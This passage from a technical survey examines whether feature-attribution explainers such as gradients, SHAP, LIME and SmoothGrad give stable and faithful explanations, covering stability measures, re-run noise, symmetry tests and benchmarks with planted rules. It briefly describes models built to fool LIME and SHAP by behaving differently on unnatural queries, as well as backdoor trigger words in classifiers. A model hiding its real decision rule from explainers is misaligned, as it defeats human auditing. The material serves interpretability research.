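- δ is greater than zero.
- The benefit depends only on the model's outputs before and after the move.
- For at least one output, staying put would not satisfy the person but some other output would.
- The possible inputs include a line segment longer than δ along which the person is free to move.

The person may be able to change every feature, change only a few at once, or move only in certain directions. In each case, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous, meaning free of sudden jumps.

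The function f(x) = x² illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose the person can move by up to 2 and wants to raise the output by at least 1. Below −0.75 only a move to the left achieves this, above 0.75 only a move to the right does, and in between both work. The attribution must therefore be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75. If it changed continuously, it would have to pass through zero somewhere in between, where it would indicate neither direction even though both work, so it has to jump.

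Fokkema and colleagues illustrate this with an automated check that rejects a profile picture if the person and the background are too similar in brightness. If the background is slightly darker than the person, the natural advice is to darken it further, and if it is slightly lighter, to lighten it. When the two match exactly, either change would work. In their test on such a picture, gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) all gave every pixel a score of zero.

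The theorem does not apply to every model. If a classifier accepts a convex region (one with no dents or holes) and people can change any feature, pointing to the nearest accepted input is both recourse sensitive and continuous. Linear classifiers meet this condition. But the conflict appears whenever two neighbouring groups of people need opposite advice, which Fokkema and colleagues expect in most non-trivial models. For example, suppose a model outputs max(a, b), and a person who wants to raise the output can change only one input. The person must raise a when a is much larger and b when b is much larger, so the advice has to switch somewhere in between.

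For recourse, they argue that useful advice should take priority over stability. But on x², a stability test would penalise the attribution that always gives usable advice and rate SmoothGrad higher, even though SmoothGrad's score of 2x gives no advice at zero. One solution is to list all the satisfactory directions, since a list, unlike a single recommendation, can change gradually.

The theorem concerns advice, not faithfulness to the model. The plain gradient of x² is 2x, which changes smoothly and describes the slope correctly everywhere. For other functions, such as max(a, b), a faithful description may itself have to jump.

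### Measures that take the model into account

If part of the change in an explanation comes from the model, it seems natural to divide the change in the explanation by how much the model changed. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, propose three such ratios because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's measure assumes that a model behaves the same way on similar inputs. They trained a small network to separate two groups of points arranged in circles. Some edited points kept their predicted class, but the network's internal values for them resembled those of the other class.

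Write r(v) for the size of the percentage change in a list of numbers v between the original input x and a nearby input x′, that is, the length of (v − v′)/v taken entry by entry. All three ratios have r(e), the percentage change in the explanation e, as their numerator, and take the largest value over nearby inputs with the same label:

$$\mathrm{RIS}=\max_{x'}\frac{r(e)}{\max(r(x),\,\epsilon_{\min})}\qquad \mathrm{RRS}=\max_{x'}\frac{r(e)}{\max(r(\mathcal L),\,\epsilon_{\min})}$$

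$$\mathrm{ROS}=\max_{x'}\frac{r(e)}{\max(\|h(x)-h(x')\|,\,\epsilon_{\min})}$$

A higher value means a less stable explanation. The small number ε_min prevents division by zero.

| Measure | What it divides by | Level of change it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Relative input stability (RIS) | Change in the input | None; it measures only the size of the edit |
| Relative representation stability (RRS) | Change in the internal values ℒ, such as a hidden layer | Internal mechanism, in part |
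| Relative output stability (ROS) | Change in the raw output scores h | Output probabilities |

None of these measures divides by the change in the function's behaviour around the input, which is what changes in max(a, b). The change in the gradient would be a suitable denominator, but then an explainer that uses the gradient would score exactly 1 on every edit, whether or not its explanations were correct.

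A high ratio therefore doesn't prove explainer failure. In the max example, the Shapley values change by about 2.8% and the input by about 1.4%, so the input ratio is about 2. The output doesn't change, so the output ratio depends entirely on ε_min. If ε_min is 0.001, the ratio is about 28, even though the Shapley values are exactly correct at both points. The representation ratio depends on how the network is built. In b + ReLU(a − b), the ReLU term goes from 0.01 to 0, a change of 100%. In a + ReLU(b − a), which computes the same function, the ReLU term goes from 0 to 0.01, and the percentage change is undefined. A large change in internal values may also have no effect on the answer, and a small one may switch the network to a different rule.

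An unchanged output is convincing evidence against the explainer only with proof that the function has not changed in any relevant way. Symmetry and constant-shift tests are meant to provide that proof.

Agarwal and colleagues compared seven explainers, including random scores as a control, on three tabular datasets about credit, bail and income. SmoothGrad was the most stable on the representation and output ratios. They did not test whether its scores were correct.

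The Explanation Reliability Index, from Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, returns to measuring the explanation alone:

$$\mathrm{ERI}(x)=\frac{1}{1+\Delta(x)}$$

Here Δ(x) is the average distance between the original explanation and those obtained after small, ordinary changes, and 1 is a perfect score. Versions of the index add noise to the input, add redundant features, compare successive versions of the model, shift the data or follow a sequence over time. Because it uses an average, the index depends less on rare worst cases than the ratios above, but the index does not divide by any change in the model. For the edit in the max example, the gradient would score 0.41 and the Shapley values 0.99.

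The guarantee for the noise version depends on the model's rate of change, so a low score may come from the model. Its proof also treats the explanation as a function of the model's output, so two inputs with the same output must get the same explanation. This requirement is a mathematical form of the Prediction Assumption, and neither the gradient nor the Shapley values satisfy it in the max example.

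Sengupta and colleagues say that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, and their results clearly show that it is not sufficient. An explainer that always gave the same scores had a perfect reliability of 1 over time, but the features it ranked highest were useless for prediction. Gradients multiplied by the input had a reliability of only 0.21, yet their top features explained 87% of the variance in the same test. On all three datasets in the main comparison, random scores drifted less over time than integrated gradients, SHAP or DeepLIFT. The claim that reliability is necessary is harder to accept, because a faithful explainer's scores must sometimes change abruptly. In a footnote on time series, Sengupta and colleagues allow for abrupt changes when the underlying signal changes, but their formula penalises those changes too.

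### Smoothing explains a different function

SmoothGrad tops the stability rankings because its averaging removes abrupt changes. The average gradient over noisy copies of an input equals the gradient of an averaged function:

$$\mathbb E_\varepsilon\big[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\big]=\nabla \tilde f(x),\qquad \tilde f(x)=\mathbb E_\varepsilon\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

So SmoothGrad correctly explains f̃ rather than f. In the max example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each input changes the gradient from (1, 0) to about (0.53, 0.47) before the edit, and from (0, 1) to about (0.47, 0.53) after it. The ratio of explanation change to input change falls from 100 to less than 6. But at the first point, the averaged function has a value of about 1.05 instead of 1.00, and slight changes in b affect its value but not that of the original function.

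Dombrowski and colleagues found that replacing ReLU with a smoother function when computing the explanation had a similar effect to SmoothGrad with less computation. The replacement largely restored the original explanations of their manipulated images. This is useful against an attacker, but it does not show that a restored explanation describes the network's behaviour at the manipulated image.

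Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, define the gap introduced by smoothing as the squared difference between the gradients of f and f̃, summed over the data. They usually cannot compute this gap directly, so they estimate it from how much a method changes the graininess of the score map. SmoothGrad's estimated gap, in their scaled units, was 0.104 on an image network with ReLU and 0.005 on a network trained with a smoother component instead. The estimate does not depend on where the high scores are on the map, so it could miss a shift from the truck to the cloud.

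Moderate smoothing can also reduce *infidelity*, which measures how badly the scores predict the output's response to larger changes in the input. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) found that increasing SmoothGrad's noise on images of handwritten digits made explanations steadily more stable, while infidelity first fell and then rose. Smoothing makes sense if the aim is to describe a whole neighbourhood of inputs. For example, (0.53, 0.47) is a better summary than (1, 0) of how max(a, b) responds to noise of about 0.1 in both inputs.

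Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, try to remove only the unwanted part of the instability. Their method follows the path of integrated gradients and divides each change in output among the inputs. A setting τ controls how evenly it does so. They split the change in an explanation into two terms:

$$\Delta\phi_i\approx\int_0^1 w_i\,\Delta\dot f\,dt+\int_0^1 \Delta w_i\,\dot f\,dt$$

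where ḟ is the rate at which the output changes along the path and wᵢ is the share that goes to input i. They describe the limit on the first term as the change that a faithful method should reflect. Raising τ lowers the limit on the second term, in proportion to 1/(2τ), without affecting the limit on the first.

In the max example, this division puts the real change in the wrong term. The output rises from 0 to 1.00 at the same rate on both paths, so the first term is zero and the whole reversal from a to b falls into the second, which the method suppresses. With τ at 3, the value Myana and colleagues recommend, the scores go from (0.58, 0.42) to (0.42, 0.58). They acknowledge that the second term also carries information about which features matter. On images, their method was on average about 47 times as stable as the next-best one, but its average lead on fidelity tests was only 0.44%.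 In the same tests, SmoothGrad did worse than integrated gradients on all six networks listed, but without results for the plain gradient, it is unclear how much of the difference was due to smoothing.

Another option is to smooth the model itself. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) combines adversarial training with smoothing inside the network. The combination improved relative output stability over adversarial training alone and kept a faithfulness score about the same or better. The explanations describe the model that people will use, so they avoid SmoothGrad's mismatch. But adversarial training also lowered ordinary accuracy. Subhash and colleagues, citing Tan and Tian, note that it is unclear whether a retrained model resembles the original, so a stable explanation of the new model cannot be used to determine why the old model's explanation changed.

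## Experiments that hold the model fixed and vary the explainer

An explainer is easier to judge when the model's computation cannot have changed. The simplest way to guarantee this is to rerun the explainer on the same input. Researchers have also added noise to a model's outputs, so that the noise never passes through the model. They have also found a few input edits that provably leave the computation unchanged.

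### Running the explainer again on the same input

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on a single tumour. The model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and it used 30 measurements to classify tumours as benign or malignant. In each run, LIME used 1,000 altered copies of the tumour's data to pick the five most important measurements. Only three measurements were picked in every run.

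More copies reduce re-run noise, and S-LIME includes a test for how many are enough. LIME can pick its features one at a time, each time adding the feature most correlated with the part of the output that the linear model does not yet account for. Suppose the two leading candidates have correlations ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ in a sample of n copies. S-LIME accepts the leader only if

$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2 \;>\; Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2v}{n}}$$

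where v measures how much the gap between the two varies from copy to copy, and Z_α is 1.64 for 95% confidence. The test asks whether a second run would put the two features in the same order, and the factor of 2 allows for sampling error in both runs. If the lead is too small, S-LIME estimates how many copies it needs and starts again. For example, if 1,000 copies give a lead of 0.8 standard errors, it asks for 1,000 × (1.64/0.8)², or about 4,200.

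Over 20 runs on one tumour, the average Jaccard index between pairs of LIME runs was 0.61 for the top measurement and 0.59 for the top five. With S-LIME, these figures rose to 1 and 0.85. The fifth-ranked measurement still varied between runs because two measurements had almost the same influence. S-LIME limits how many perturbed copies of the input it generates, because no number of copies can separate two features that are exactly tied.

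LIME did much worse on a network that predicts sepsis from 600 features of hospital records, with indices between 0.17 and 0.37 for two patients. S-LIME raised them to between 0.78 and 1, using up to 100,000 copies. But Zhou and colleagues warn that a linear model with a few features may not suit such a complicated network, in which case repeated runs would consistently give a poor description of it.

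Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, report the noise instead of trying to remove it. Their versions of LIME and SHAP treat the model's output on each altered copy as the linear model's prediction plus an error. From this they calculate a credible interval for each score, a range that should contain the noise-free value 95% of the time. One example comes from COMPAS, a dataset on whether defendants were arrested again. With 100 copies, the intervals of the features overlapped, so their order meant little. With 2,000 copies the intervals were narrow enough to show that "Female" had the highest score. The variance of a score is roughly

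$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi_i)\approx\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi N}$$

where N is the number of copies, s² is the average squared error of the linear fit and π̄ is the average weight that a copy receives. Four times as many copies therefore halve the uncertainty. For images of the handwritten digit 4, the number of copies needed ranged from 200 to 20,000, depending on the image and the precision required.

Slack and colleagues tested the intervals by computing them from 100 copies and checking whether they contained the scores computed from 10,000. They did in 91% to 97% of cases for LIME and 88% to 98% for SHAP. These are good results, but the score from 10,000 copies is only what the same explainer converges to. As the number of copies grows, the uncertainty about the scores shrinks to zero, while the error term approaches the misfit between the linear model and the classifier.

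Slack and colleagues also tested their versions of LIME and SHAP against the ordinary ones, using Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's stability measure, which compares explanations of nearby inputs. Their versions choose the altered copies more efficiently and, with the same number of copies, were 53% more stable on average. The classifiers were the same, so part of the instability this measure finds between nearby inputs is probably random variation between runs of the explainer.

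A recent measure tells users how far down a ranking they can trust. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, run an explainer 50 times on one input, which gives each feature a spread of scores. They measure how well two features' spreads p and q are separated by

$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int \min(p,q)}{\int \max(p,q)}$$

which is 0 when the spreads coincide and 1 when they do not overlap. The ranking is reliable down to position k if every pair among the top k features is separated by at least a chosen threshold. On four tabular datasets with a random forest, SHAP's reliable ranking was at least as long as LIME's for 74% to 100% of inputs, while the reverse was true for 0% to 36%. On two of the datasets, SHAP gave practically identical scores in every run because its sample was so large. It may lose this advantage on text, where there are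 far more subsets to sample.

A study that reports the average effect of an input edit needs to compare it with the average difference between two runs on the unedited input. The same applies to circuit-discovery methods, whose results can also vary between runs.

### Rounding off people's ages

In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) made this comparison with a random forest that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel trained the forest, froze it, and then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of their age group. With three groups of equal width, for instance, everyone under 41.3 was given an age of 29.2. Patel then used LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that samples subsets of features, to explain the predictions for the same 120 people with exact and with rounded ages.

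Patel measured re-run noise by comparing runs with different random seeds on the exact ages. The median change in the score for age was 0.00036 for SHAP and 0.00226 for LIME. The table shows the median change after rounding divided by this noise, so a value of 1 means the two were equal. A change in the SHAP score counts as large in the table if it exceeded 95% of the changes between re-runs.

| Age groups | SHAP: change ÷ noise | LIME: change ÷ noise | Predicted class changed | Large SHAP change, same class |
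|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% | 94% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% | 73% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% | 52% |
| 3, equal numbers of people | 17.0 | 1.2 | 1.7% | 90% |
| 5, equal numbers of people | 9.9 | 1.0 | 3.3% | 85% |
| 10, equal numbers of people | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% | 45% |

With five or more groups, the effect on LIME was no larger than the difference between two of its runs on unchanged data. Without the noise measurement, a study could have reported all six LIME results as effects of rounding. Rounding may still have had an effect where the ratio was below 1. Patel used the same random seed before and after rounding, so both explanations had the same sampling errors and much of the noise cancelled, whereas the noise measurement used different seeds. Someone comparing one ordinary LIME run before rounding with another after it could not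 have seen the effect.

In the SHAP figures, "large" means large relative to very small noise. With ten groups containing equal numbers of people, 45% of the changes counted as large even though the median change was 0.0009, or less than a tenth of a percentage point of probability. With three groups of equal width, the median change was 0.0215, or about two percentage points. The three most important features were typically the same before and after rounding.

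Nor do these changes show that SHAP failed. The forest's parameters were frozen, but it received different ages. Patel proves that for KernelSHAP, explaining the forest with a rounding step in front of it is exactly the same as explaining the original forest for a person with a rounded age, provided the background data is also rounded. Where SHAP fills in the absent features from a person b in that data, this follows because rounding acts on age alone:

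$$q(\text{features } S \text{ from } x,\ \text{the rest from } b)=\text{features } S \text{ from } q(x),\ \text{the rest from } q(b)$$

Here q rounds the age, x is the person and S is the set of features that are present. Rounding before or after combining the two people gives the same result. The experiment therefore belongs with the input edits, and the correct score for age may well change when the forest receives a 20-year-old's age as 29.2. The size of the SHAP change correlated with the change in predicted probability at 0.42 to 0.76, so some of the SHAP change was related to the change in output. For LIME the correlation was only about 0.1.

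Patel gives three possible reasons for the difference between the explainers. First, SHAP scores must add up to the output minus its average, so any shift in the output has to change some feature's score. In LIME, the constant term of the linear model can absorb the shift. Second, LIME's linear model may average across the steps that rounding creates. Third, LIME's larger noise could hide an effect as big as SHAP's. If the second or third reason is right, LIME's apparent stability would come from its inaccuracy.

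### Noise on the outputs instead of the inputs

In *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy* (2022), Tang, Chen and Ji tried to bypass the model. They left the text unchanged, added random noise to the model's class probabilities, and rescaled them to sum to 1. The explainer then worked from these noisy probabilities.

The experimenters tested LIME and two ways of estimating Shapley values. Kernel Shapley fits a weighted linear model, much as LIME does, and Sample Shapley averages over randomly chosen orders of the words. The classifiers were a convolutional network (CNN), a network that reads words in sequence (LSTM) and BERT. They were tested on two sets of film reviews, one of news articles and one of questions. For comparison, the experimenters also added noise to the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. They used five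 noise levels, starting at zero, and at each level chose the amounts so that both kinds of noise left the model about equally accurate.

Output noise at any level barely changed the ranking of the words or which five scored highest. As input noise increased, the rankings grew steadily less similar to the originals. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model is probably the main source of fragile explanations.

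Whether the experiment supports this depends on a detail of how they added the noise. LIME queries the classifier on hundreds of altered copies of a text. Suppose all of the copies receive the same random draw, with noise ε_k for class k and a total of E over all classes. For each copy z, the disturbed probability is then

$$\tilde P_k(z)=\frac{P_k(z)+\varepsilon_k}{1+E}=a\,P_k(z)+c,\qquad a=\frac{1}{1+E},\quad c=\frac{\varepsilon_k}{1+E}$$

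The numbers a and c are the same for every copy. In LIME's linear model, c changes only the constant term, and a multiplies every word's score. Shapley values are averages of differences between outputs, so c cancels and a multiplies every score. As long as a is positive, the ranking of the words cannot change. A shared draw would therefore produce the reported result with any explainer of this type, whether or not the explainer is accurate.

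If each copy instead receives its own draw, the noise does cause errors in the scores. With half of the words removed at random, a word's LIME score is roughly the average output of the copies that contain it minus the average output of those that do not. If the noise has standard deviation s and there are L copies, each average covers L/2 of them, and the error in the difference is about 2s/√L. This agrees with the variance formula of Slack and colleagues when every copy has weight 1. For s = 0.1 and 1,000 copies, the error is only about 0.006, so a stable ranking would show that LIME averages out small disturbances.

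The noise in the paper was much larger. The listed variances run from 0.25 to 1, so s runs from 0.5 to 1. With the 200 copies LIME used, the error would be between 0.07 and 0.14. A sentence in SST-2 has 19 words on average, so if the scores added up to 1 and all had the same sign, the average score would be about 0.05. Errors of up to 0.14 would scramble most rankings of words by score. Rescaling would make this worse, because it divides by 1 + E, which can be close to zero.

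The paper does not state whether the copies shared a single draw of noise. The noise in its formula has an index for the class but not for the copy, which suggests that they did. The flat results also suggest this. The paper's entry in the ACL Anthology, a library of language-processing research, lists no code to check this against.

A shared draw does not fit perfectly either. With two classes and the listed variances, 1 + E would be negative about 8% of the time at the weakest noise level above zero and 24% of the time at the strongest. A negative value would reverse the word ranking, unless the experimenters ranked words by the absolute size of their scores. Tang calls the noise slight in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Fragile Interpretations*, a master's thesis on the same experiment. But independent noise for each class, at a variance of 0.25, would change the label of even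 a completely certain two-class prediction about one time in seven. The actual noise may have been smaller than the published values. A shared draw is the likelier explanation, but the evidence does not establish it.

Tang and colleagues also used simulations to check whether LIME's linear fit magnifies errors in the outputs. They calculated the condition number, which limits how much a small relative error in the data can grow in the solution, for 200 copies of an artificial text. It was below 7 in all 500 simulations for 20 words and mostly below 13 for texts of up to 40 words, while the warning threshold is 30. This is better evidence that LIME tolerates small errors, at least for short texts. But the simulation does not cover texts with more words than copies, and the longer film reviews in the main experiment could have up to 250 words.

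Neither version of the output test could detect systematic error. When LIME removes words from "a sometimes tedious film", it queries the classifier on fragments such as "a tedious", which the classifier may handle differently from whole sentences. Output noise leaves these fragments unchanged, but an input edit changes them and may change the resulting error too. The experiment also leaves out gradient methods, which many of the early fragility studies examined.

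A simpler argument supports part of Tang and colleagues' conclusion. LIME and sampled Shapley values depend only on the classifier's outputs on the altered copies and on the explainer's random choices. If the random choices are the same before and after an edit, a changed explanation must come from changed outputs on those copies. In this sense the model is always the source, and no experiment is needed. But the changed outputs may all be on fragments that nobody would write, while the classifier treats the complete sentences exactly alike. The argument is consistent with Ju and colleagues' view that an unchanged label is no reason to blame the explainer, but it does not show that the classifier used different evidence in the original text.

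Another weakness of the comparison with input noise is that stronger noise also lowered the model's accuracy. Some predictions must therefore have changed, and their explanations should change too.

### Edits that provably leave the computation unchanged

Patel points out that if an explainer queries altered copies of the input, a test of the explainer alone would require the model's outputs to match on all of those copies as well as on the input itself. Two kinds of edit meet this condition.

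In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017), Kindermans and colleagues added a constant, m, to every input and cancelled it inside the network. The first layer typically computes Wx + b, where x is the input, W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants called the bias. If the input becomes x + m and the bias becomes b − Wm, the layer's output stays exactly the same, and so do the outputs of all later layers. This holds for every input, including altered copies given the same shift. In their test, one network received images of digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the other received the same images with values from −1 to 0.

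A two-pixel example shows which explainers can fail. The first network computes x₁ + 2x₂, and the second computes x₁ + 2x₂ + 3 after each pixel value is lowered by 1. If both pixels are white, the first network receives (1, 1), the second receives (0, 0), and both output 3.

| Explainer | Scores with values from 0 to 1 | Scores with values from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
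| Gradient × input | (1, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | (1, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |

Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern on real images. Plain gradients passed, gradients multiplied by the input failed, and integrated gradients passed or failed depending on the baseline. Leave-one-out would also fail in the example if erasing a pixel meant setting it to zero. These failures are clear false alarms, because the explanation changes while the computation stays the same. They occur because a baseline of zero is a black image in the first network and a white one in the second, so the two sets of scores compare the picture with different things. The problem is using a fixed value to represent absence, not the averaging in integrated gradients.

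Symmetries provide the other guarantee. Some models produce the same output however someone rearranges the input in a certain way. In 2023, Crabbé and van der Schaar used such models in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*. If g is a rearrangement that never changes the model's output, the scores should move together with the features they belong to. The test measures how nearly this is true, averaged over all the rearrangements in a set G:

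$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} s\big(e(g\,x),\; g\,e(x)\big)$$

Here e is the explainer and s is a measure of similarity that equals 1 when the two explanations match.

The function max(a, b) has such a symmetry, because swapping its inputs doesn't change the result. The earlier edit from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00) is this swap. Gradients, integrated gradients, leave-one-out and Shapley values all pass the symmetry test, because their scores swap along with the inputs. The gradient passes despite its abrupt reversal, because under this test a correct explanation should swap its scores when the inputs swap.

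Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that many gradient methods and methods that erase features pass if the rearrangement leaves the baseline unchanged. Explainers that describe a prediction by concepts (such as stripes in an image) or by similar training examples failed more often. These explainers use the internal values of one layer. If rearranging the input changes those values, the explanation can change even though later layers cancel the effect.

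They also show that averaging an explanation of this kind over all the rearrangements makes it pass. This guarantees that the averaged explanation is consistent, but not that it is correct. An attribution method that gave every feature the same score would also pass perfectly. Passing the symmetry test therefore rules out only one kind of error, though failing it is strong evidence against an explainer. Scores for explainers that sample at random also need an allowance for noise between runs, which is enough to keep them from a perfect score.

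Few edits to language have a comparable guarantee. Shuffling the words doesn't affect a classifier that adds up fixed word weights, but the output of BERT and other modern language models depends on word order, so the shuffled texts in the study of enterprise systems by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues could have changed the models' reasoning.

The constant shift does carry over to BERT, which adds a word's embedding to an embedding for its position. Adding the same numbers to every word embedding and subtracting them from every position embedding leaves each sum unchanged. Multiplying the gradient by the word embedding would still give different scores. This would expose a weakness in the explainer, though without changing any word of the text.

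Some trivial edits to the text are also safe. A model that converts everything to lower case receives the same input from "Film" and "film". An explainer that removes all occurrences of a word together may still treat them as two different words, so capitalising one of them could change the explanation. That would certainly be an explainer failure, though it would reveal only how the explainer prepares the text. Synonyms such as "tedious" and "exasperating" have different embeddings in any normally trained model, and there is no general proof that swapping them leaves the model's computation unchanged. That guarantee has to come from the way the model is built, for example by giving both words the same embedding.

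## Models built with a known answer

A planted model is one that researchers build or train so that they know in advance which rule it uses on each input. They can therefore tell whether an edit changed the rule, and score each explanation as a correct report, a false alarm or a miss. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), a benchmark for statistical audits of language models, uses the same logic. When the experimenters plant no effect, every effect a method flags is a false positive.

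### Networks with hand-set weights

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, wrote the weights of an image network by hand instead of training it. The network finds which of several colours covers the most pixels in a picture of coloured patches on a plain background. To recognise a colour, it checks the red, green and blue values of a pixel separately and combines the results:

$$C(r,g,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r)+I_G(g)+I_B(b)-2\big)$$

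Each I is 1 if the value matches the target and 0 if it doesn't, so C is 1 only when all three match. Later layers count the pixels of each colour and turn the counts into class probabilities. Each patch pixel therefore raises the probability of its own colour and lowers the probability of the others, while background pixels have no effect.

Small choices determined whether an explainer found these pixels. Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline (0, 0, 0) but passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey (20, 20, 20). LIME passed or failed depending on how it divided the picture into segments. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the right pixels but often confused those that counted for a colour with those that counted against it.

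In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built a series of small networks, each with one kind of behaviour. In one of them, a category decides how much weight a number receives, as when a person's age group determines how much salary matters for a credit score. Integrated gradients matched the expected scores exactly, while sampled Shapley values had an average squared error of 0.073. The difference may be partly a matter of definition. Gradients multiplied by the input also matched exactly, which suggests that the expected scores give the number all the credit. Shapley values give the category a share because it affects how much the number counts, so even fully knowing the mechanism does not settle which scores are correct.

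These networks can also expose software faults. DeepLIFT did very badly on one of them, and Lee and colleagues traced the error to a widely used software library that applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. Moving the step to the right place reduced the error to zero.

Knowing a model's rule for ordinary inputs is not enough to test an explainer if the model treats the explainer's altered copies differently. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that follow a fixed rule on realistic inputs but behave differently on unnatural ones. LIME and SHAP query mostly unnatural inputs, so they reported the wrong rule, though their scores may have been accurate for the copies they sampled. If an edit changed the rule for realistic inputs but not the behaviour on those copies, the explanation would stay the same and the explainer would miss the change.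 *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against such attacks.

Trained networks can behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs even without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues imitated this in AttributionLab by adding channels that disturb the count whenever a pixel has an unplanned colour. They then checked a common test of explainers, which inserts pixels in order of the scores an explainer gives them and measures the output. The extra channels reduced the correlation between the test's ranking of explainers and their true ranking from 0.42 to 0.02.

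### Transformers with a known circuit

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The program determines the circuit, so researchers can check a circuit-discovery method's findings against it. But most of the weights and internal values in a compiled transformer are zero, unlike in a trained one.

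In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train transformers to contain the compiled circuits while looking more like ordinary models. They match each component of the compiled model to a component of the new one. During training, they apply activation patching to matched components in both models and penalise the new model if the outputs differ. Unmatched components could still influence the answer, so Gupta and colleagues patch those too and penalise any change in the output. They train their 16 main models until both tests give perfect results on held-out inputs.

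ACDC tests connections by intervening on them. On these models, it found the true connections significantly more reliably than subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep. Earlier comparisons, which used circuits that researchers had found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between the two methods. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of an intervention, did poorly, but a version that uses integrated gradients did about as well as ACDC.

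Each InterpBench model uses one circuit for the whole task, so two sets of inputs should yield the same circuit as long as every component matters for both. This makes the models suitable for measuring false alarms, although Gupta and colleagues did not use them this way. They cannot reveal misses, because the correct circuit never changes.

Later benchmarks build on these models. *MIB* (2025) includes one so that it can count a circuit's correct and incorrect connections, rather than rely only on how much of the full model's behaviour the circuit reproduces. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds descriptions of 163 components in 84 circuits to test whether AI agents can work out what each component does.

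### Planted words and rules

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted rules in ordinary text classifiers through the training data. They copied some of the texts, inserted artificial words and set the label according to those words. They used three kinds of rule:

- One word determines the label.
- One word determines the label, but only if a second word is also present.
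- The order of two words determines the label.

For the two-word rules, they also inserted only one of the words into some of the original texts and left the label unchanged, so that the model would learn to check for both.

The score is precision, the share of the top-ranked words that were planted. It uses the top word for the one-word rule and the top two words for the other rules. The table shows some of the results on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews.

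| Explainer | BERT, one word | BERT, word in context | LSTM, one word | LSTM, word in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | 0.29 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

No explainer was best in every case. Gradient size was almost perfect as an explainer for BERT, but for the LSTM it found only half of the planted words when the rule involved two words.

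A planted word can also cause a real change in the model's reasoning that the explainer reports correctly. In an example from *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), inserting the planted word "entirely" into a text moved the highest attribution from "brilliant" to "entirely".

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, put the rules in the instructions instead of the training data. The study used language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text. The smallest model followed only 33.7% of the planted rules and the larger ones 88% to 97%, so Delaunay scored the explainers only where the model had followed the rule. When either of two triggers was enough to determine the answer, SHAP detected the relationship between them in 57.1% to 82.1% of cases. This rose to 89.3% to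 100% when SHAP worked from log-odds, which, unlike probabilities, do not flatten out near certainty. *Pando* (2026) plants decision trees in language models, along with true or false stated reasons for the models' answers.

### A model with a switch

Most of these studies score one explanation at a time. Telling explainer failure from a real change in the model's reasoning requires pairs of inputs and a model that switches between rules, so that some edits change which rule it uses and others do not. Several benchmarks contain part of this design.

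*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) compares explanations before and after adding an object to a picture of a scene. The object also appeared in training pictures of every kind of scene, so it cannot help a classifier tell them apart. The area it covers should therefore receive a lower score than the original scenery did, and the benchmark counts a false positive when it does not. But the correct answer is always a decrease, so an explainer that lowered the score of every edited area would pass.

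*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) uses artificial data in which one number can switch the rule that sets the label. In one dataset, the label depends on the first two numbers if the eleventh is negative, and on four others if not. SHAP found 72% of the numbers that mattered, but 38% of those it picked did not matter. For LIME, the figures were 54% and 51%. Some errors were unavoidable because each explainer had to pick five numbers even when only three mattered, which makes about 20% of the picks wrong on average. The same data could be used to test how explanations respond to edits, since moving the eleventh number from −0.1 to 0.1 switches the rule, while moving it from 0.1 to 0.3 does not. *Hide&Seek* does not compare such pairs. *OpenXAI* (2022) includes similar data, with different weights for each cluster of data points.

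| Design | What the researchers know | Does it test input edits? |
|---|---|---|
| AttributionLab | Every weight | No |
| XAI-Units | Every weight | In one test, but without correct scores |
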